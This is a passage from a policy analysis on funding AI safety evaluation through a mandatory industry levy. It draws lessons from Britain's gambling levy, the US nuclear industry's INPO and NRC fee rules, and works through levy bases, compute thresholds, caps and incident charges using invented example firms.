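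Private organisations can still receive the money. In April 2026 the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, a government body responsible for prevention in England, announced £25.4 million in grants. Recipients included the charities GamCare and YGAM, as well as BetBlocker, which offers software that blocks gambling sites (SBC News, 2026).

The change caused difficulties for some of the organisations already doing the work. GambleAware, the charity that had received most of the voluntary funding, announced that it would close by March 2026 as its work moved to public bodies. NHS England did not begin commissioning treatment under the new system until April 2026, a year after the levy started. GamCare, the largest frontline charity in the field, built a £16 million reserve to protect its services, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under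 levy transition* (2026).

It is too early to say whether fewer people are harming themselves by gambling. The government planned to publish its first annual report on the levy in summer 2026, but the report is meant to show where the money went. If harm does fall later, it would be hard to attribute this to the levy because the government is also changing other gambling rules.

#### What this suggests for the AI Safety Fund

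The gambling case supports the argument for making contributions compulsory. Funding more than doubled within two years once companies no longer decided how much to give. The AI Safety Fund has raised far less from much richer companies, so a levy would probably produce a larger increase.

Keeping evaluators in business during the change would be the difficult part. Apollo Research and SecureBio can't easily wait a year for the government to choose its first grants, and neither is likely to have £16 million in reserve. Lawmakers could let the existing fund finish its grants and give developers credit for contributions during the first year, so they would have no reason to stop contributing early.

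Gambling treatment also changes less over time than AI evaluation. A clinic can use much the same methods for years and does not need access to a betting company's secret code. An AI fund that divided its income into fixed shares for biological, cyber and other risks could soon be spending too much on the wrong one. Like the gambling levy, an AI levy could have independent bodies award the money, but it could let them change the shares every year.

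In both gambling and AI, a few large companies would pay most of the levy. The government kept gambling companies from controlling the money by moving spending decisions to health and research bodies. Britain already has an equivalent body for AI, the AI Security Institute. Much of the evaluation could stay there, with grants for private teams that have skills it lacks.

### Nuclear operators and their voluntary inspectors

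The strongest objection to mandatory levies is based on the American nuclear industry's experience. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law made them join, but every US electricity company with a nuclear plant is now a member and pays for the institute's work.

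INPO monitors operating data, sends teams to inspect plants and shares what one plant learns with the others. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

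The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but this is weak evidence that INPO improved safety, because such accidents are rare anyway and the government tightened its own rules after 1979. Better evidence comes from a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, reported by Camacho, which modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An emergency shutdown costs about $10 million even in a simple case, according to an INPO executive, so a plant can make money by following INPO's advice.

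#### Why companies stay

Membership is voluntary, but leaving would be expensive. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. A single mutual insurer covers almost all the property of American nuclear utilities (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024), so a plant that INPO criticised could not easily find another insurer. The blogger Jack Devanney, who strongly favours INPO over government inspectors, thinks that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. That may be an exaggeration, but it is consistent with nobody having left.

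The regulator supports INPO too. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to the institute. The two bodies also jointly wrote the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety under an international convention.

Nuclear companies also have a selfish reason to help each other. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, as the Fukushima accident in Japan did in Germany, which then shut down its reactors. US companies share liability for very large accidents under the Price-Anderson Act.

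AI developers have only some of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate on safety. A disaster caused by one model could bring strict regulation for all developers, but a smaller failure may just send customers to a competitor. Nuclear plants in different regions rarely compete for the same customers, so their operators don't lose business by telling each other how to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and if one explained how it fixed a dangerous weakness, it might reveal how its model works. The Frontier Model Forum shares some information, but it has neither inspectors like INPO's nor an insurer that would punish a member for leaving.

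#### The problem with newcomers

INPO is now having trouble getting new companies to join, a problem that a voluntary AI body might have from the start. Dozens of new companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build reactors, and some see INPO as more red tape. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

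Some of the others may join later. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Oklo, one of the nine in the pilot programme, hoped to join the supplier programme that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit because nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO built its methods around large conventional plants, and it accepts that the new designs are different.

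AI models change much faster than reactors, so an AI version of INPO would face this problem every few months. A single refusal to join would also matter more. INPO still inspects every existing nuclear plant in the country if one reactor start-up stays out, but AI evaluators could miss the most dangerous model if one of five leading developers did. A levy could make that developer pay, but evaluators would get access only if the developer also had a separate duty to accept inspections.

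#### Confidential reports and a smaller regulator

INPO's findings are mostly secret. A citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One complained to a US senator that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations even though INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC and barred their public release. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too friendly with the industry that pays them and lends them about one-sixth of their workforce.

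The arrangement can also weaken government oversight. In 2026 the NRC was planning to inspect power plants less often, and Nieh justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the new companies don't join INPO, the government could be cutting its inspections just as more reactors operate without INPO's. Trout worries that private oversight might stop governments from building expertise, and that worry applies here even though the government already has expertise.

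An AI levy could pay for inspectors as skilled as INPO's, who would have to report serious dangers to the government. Developers could keep ordinary mistakes confidential, so that their engineers would still have a reason to speak openly. Some of the levy should also pay for testers inside CAISI, so that the agency would not have to rely entirely on the private inspectors.

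## How would the cost be divided among developers?

The fairest practical arrangement is probably to divide most of a levy according to AI revenue and charge each developer separately for the hours evaluators spend on its models. Every levy base (the quantity that sets each firm's share) has faults, though. Developers can easily disguise AI revenue as income from other products, and a developer that gives its model away earns hardly any AI revenue.

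New York and Illinois both charge developers pro rata shares without specifying the base for calculating them. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that regulators in either state had chosen one. The National Law Review's guide advises developers to record their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue, but only to determine whether New York's law covers them.

### How New York divides its other bills

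The New York department that will bill AI developers already divides its costs in several ways, under a statute published in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. Insurers pay in proportion to their premiums for New York risks. Banks and cryptocurrency firms pay in the proportions the head of the department considers "just and reasonable".

For cryptocurrency firms, the department turned that phrase into a formula. It sorts them into small, medium and large categories by the value of the currency they hold for customers and their number of New York transactions, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. It then adds an amount for the basic cost of examinations.

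DIGIT could do something similar for AI by sorting developers into categories by their New York revenue. Small errors in measuring revenue wouldn't change a firm's bill if it stayed in the same category, but a firm that just crosses a boundary may owe much more. The department can suspend a cryptocurrency firm's licence 30 days after a missed payment deadline, but DIGIT couldn't use that penalty because AI developers have no licence to suspend.

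### Five possible levy bases

| Levy base | Ease of measurement | How to avoid it | Entrants | Open-weight developers | Foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Very easy | Stay below the threshold | Very heavy | Heavy if they earn little | Full bill even with few local customers |
| Group revenue | Easy, from audited accounts | Sell off the AI business | Light, unless they have a large parent | Light for specialists, heavy for conglomerates | Pay for sales made elsewhere |
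| AI revenue | Harder when firms sell AI in packages | Attribute the income to other products | Light | Very light | Fair if only local sales count |
| Training compute | Hard, because firms keep it secret | Under-report, or train more efficiently | Heavy before the first sales | Same as for other developers | Hard to check abroad |
| Capital spending | Easy in total, hard for AI alone | Rent computers | Light if they rent | Light if they rent | Hard to check for private firms |

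An equal split makes sense for costs that barely depend on a developer's size, such as processing a registration. It is a poor way to pay for testing, because a firm with one model would pay as much as a firm with twenty.

Group revenue measures ability to pay and is hard to manipulate, but it has little to do with AI risk. If a company sold more phones, its share of the levy would rise even though its AI was no more dangerous.

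AI revenue is somewhat better on this point because a model with more customers can usually harm more people. But revenue may not reflect the risk from unreleased models. One of the models involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model, which presumably had no sales.

A levy based on AI revenue would also need rules for what counts as AI revenue. If an office software package costs $30 a month with AI and $20 without, regulators could count the $10 difference. If a product is sold only with AI, they could use the price of a comparable AI subscription. They would also have to avoid counting resold AI twice. If a developer sells access to its model for $60 to a company that resells it for $100, the reseller should count only the $40 it adds.

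Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, once seemed the best match for risk, but large differences in efficiency between developers have weakened the link. The number of operations also depends on the number format. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov notes, in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations in a low-precision format as in a common higher-precision one. Under a levy on training compute, two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same time and owe very different amounts.

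Regulators would also need to see what computing is done inside the data centres. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job for auditors. They argue that with extra safeguards the error could be about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be good enough for many purposes, but on an $80 million bill it would be almost $5 million. Some developers might cooperate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators check how it allocates its computing power.

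Dividing the cost by capital spending could often charge the wrong company, because a developer that rents its chips has little capital spending to report, while the cloud company that owns them has a lot. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's total. The 0.05% contribution that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would therefore need a rule for rented computers.

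Developers that publish their model weights are a difficult case for any levy based on revenue, because other companies may earn most of the money by hosting the models. Publishing weights still counts as deploying a model under the RAISE Act, since the definition in the New York State Senate's text includes making a model available for copying. A levy on AI revenue could charge the hosting companies. This would also cover some sales of models from foreign developers that have no American assets and do not pay their levy bills.

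### Dividing two budgets among five firms

This example uses five invented firms. Alder is a conglomerate that mostly sells phones and advertising, and Birch mostly sells business software. Cedar, Dogwood and Elm sell only AI. Cedar is the largest of these three, Dogwood is much smaller, and Elm is the smallest, though its revenue is still five times New York's threshold.

The first table divides the $10.4 million that New York has reportedly budgeted for the RAISE Act, assuming that developers repay all of it.

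| Firm | Group revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | By group revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $350 billion | $35 billion | $2.08 million | $7.28 million | $3.64 million |
| Birch | $100 billion | $15 billion | $2.08 million | $2.08 million | $1.56 million |
| Cedar | $40 billion | $40 billion | $2.08 million | $0.83 million | $4.16 million |
| Dogwood | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.08 million | $0.16 million | $0.78 million |
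| Elm | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.08 million | $0.05 million | $0.26 million |

This makes little financial difference to the larger firms. Alder's bill doubles if its phone and advertising businesses count, but the extra $3.64 million is about 0.001% of its revenue.

A national fund for evaluation and incident response might need $200 million a year.

| Firm | Equal shares | By group revenue | By AI revenue |
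|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 million | $140 million | $70 million |
| Birch | $40 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cedar | $40 million | $16 million | $80 million |
| Dogwood | $40 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Elm | $40 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Counting non-AI revenue would shift $80 million a year of the cost from the three specialists to the two conglomerates. Alder would pay 70% of the cost with 35% of the AI sales, while Cedar, which sells the most AI, would pay 8%. That split would be hard to defend as a charge for AI safety.

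Elm would pay 1.6% of its revenue if the cost were split equally, compared with 0.2% if the fund charged by AI revenue. If the fund charged by training compute, and Elm did 15% of the five firms' training while trying to catch up, it would owe $30 million, six times its charge based on AI revenue.

### The problem with 10^26 operations

The law must define which developers pay before it can divide the cost among them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the same thresholds for California and New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois also uses these thresholds.

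In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). This made the computing threshold look badly out of date. Kaplan adds that the figures include the later stages of training, which New York's threshold also counts, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving them out.

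Anthropic would still owe New York's charge if even one of its models is above the threshold. Nesov points out that the statement does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more. The Act also covers any firm that "has trained" such a model, with no time limit, so a developer can't avoid the charge just by making its next model smaller.

But an equally efficient competitor that never crossed the threshold would owe nothing, however much it earned. If Cedar stayed below the threshold, the other four firms would have to cover the whole $200 million. Under a levy based on AI revenue, Alder's bill would rise from $70 million to about $117 million, and Elm's from $5 million to $8.3 million.

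The training-compute threshold also affects what regulators can do with the money. A levy might charge a developer on all its AI revenue even if the state's safety duties applied only to its largest models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a cutoff of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

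Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to cover more models from Anthropic than from most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. The $500 million revenue test would still protect small companies.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Nesov guesses that recent improvements let developers get the same result with about a third of the computation. Two improvements of that size would offset nearly all of a tenfold cut in the threshold.

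Another possible basis for the levy is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but it misses much of what those stages add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Lawmakers could use capability tests instead, but if levy-funded evaluators ran the tests, they would have a financial reason to find that models were powerful, because their findings would decide which developers had to fund them.

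Spending is a better threshold, because an efficient developer still has to pay for researchers and failed experiments. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 includes a spending test. Anthropic's framework for a federal law, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, but only if they also train very large models. Its coverage therefore still depends on where Congress sets the computing threshold.

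A levy can also charge only for revenue above the threshold, as an income tax does, so that a developer doesn't owe a large sum as soon as it crosses. If each of the five firms were exempt on its first $500 million, raising the $200 million fund would require a rate of about 0.205% on the rest of their revenue. A developer with $510 million in AI revenue would then owe about $20,000. The same developer would owe about $1 million if the levy applied to all of its revenue once it crossed the threshold.

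### How the nuclear regulator charges

Under a 2019 law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress funds some activities instead, such as preparing rules for advanced reactors.

The NRC first bills companies by the hour for work on their own licence applications and inspections, at a little over $300 an hour in recent years. It then divides the remaining costs among licence holders through annual fees. For large power reactors, a simplified version of the formula is:

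annual fee = (cost of regulating power reactors − expected hourly fees) ÷ number of reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the costs that its hourly fees don't cover equally among large reactors. If regulation cost $600 million, hourly fees brought in $130 million and there were 94 reactors, each would owe $5 million, which is close to what a large reactor actually pays. The NRC can use equal shares because large reactors need fairly similar supervision. Small modular reactors pay on a scale based on their power.

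An AI levy could copy the split and divide the annual part among developers in proportion to their AI revenue. Suppose $80 million of the $200 million went to examining particular models and $120 million to shared work such as a public test suite. Cedar would owe $48 million for the shared work. If evaluators spent 100,000 hours on its models at $400 an hour, it would owe another $40 million, or $88 million in total. A competitor with the same revenue but fewer or simpler models would pay less.

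Charging developers an hourly fee for evaluations matches risk better than charging by revenue alone, because a model with dangerous abilities usually needs more tests. It also makes open-weight developers pay for evaluating their models even if they have no sales. The fund should collect the hourly fees and pay the evaluators itself, as under pooled payment.

Hourly fees can be hard on new companies, whose first applications often take the longest to review. Congress responded in 2024 by lowering the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants. An AI fund could also charge a lower rate for a developer's first model and recover the difference through the annual charge.

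Evaluators who bill by the hour also have little reason to hurry. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set deadlines for its decisions and enforce them by capping its hourly fees. A similar cap for AI would bring back the risk that evaluators stop early when they are close to finding something serious. Independent checks of their time records, along with a procedure for approving extra hours, would be safer.

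### Keeping the budget under control

A levy without a limit would give the fund little reason to control its costs. Congress could cap the total at $200 million, rising with inflation, and cap each developer's bill at 0.3% of its AI revenue. If Cedar then fell outside the levy, the other four firms would pay at most $180 million and the fund would have to spend $20 million less. Under the EU's platform fee, by contrast, competitors pay whatever a capped company doesn't.

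The fund would also need a reserve in case its income stopped. If fixed costs such as rent and salaries were $90 million a year, an 18-month reserve would be $135 million. The fund could build it in five years by saving $27 million a year. Those savings should count towards the cap, or the reserve could become a way around it. Once the reserve was full, any surplus should reduce the next year's bills.

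Published accounts should separate testing, incident response and administration, and show how much of each the fund recovered through hourly fees. Publishing every developer's bill would be more awkward, because competitors could work out each developer's revenue. If the rate was 0.2%, they could calculate from an $80 million bill that Cedar had $40 billion in AI revenue. The fund could publish the rate and the total while an outside auditor checked the individual bills.

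Lawmakers might review the rate and the levy base every three years. The regulator should review the threshold at least once a year, because training efficiency changes quickly. The oil-spill tax has repeatedly lapsed when Congress failed to renew it, so the levy should continue during a review unless lawmakers vote to end it.

#### Charges after an incident

When a model causes an incident, its developer should repay the fund for the response, which might cost $3 million for a breach like the one at Hugging Face. If nobody could identify the developer, the whole industry would pay.

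A developer that suspects its own model might keep quiet to avoid the bill. The law could waive the first $1 million if the developer alerted the victims and the regulator within 72 hours of first suspecting it. The charge should also cover only the cost of the response, and fines should stay out of the fund, as they do at the US audit regulator.

A very large incident could empty the reserve before investigators found the cause. The law could then let the fund charge all developers up to an extra quarter of that year's levy. In the example, the full charge would raise another $50 million, of which Cedar would pay $20 million and Elm $1.25 million. The fund should repay them if it later recovers the money from the developer responsible.
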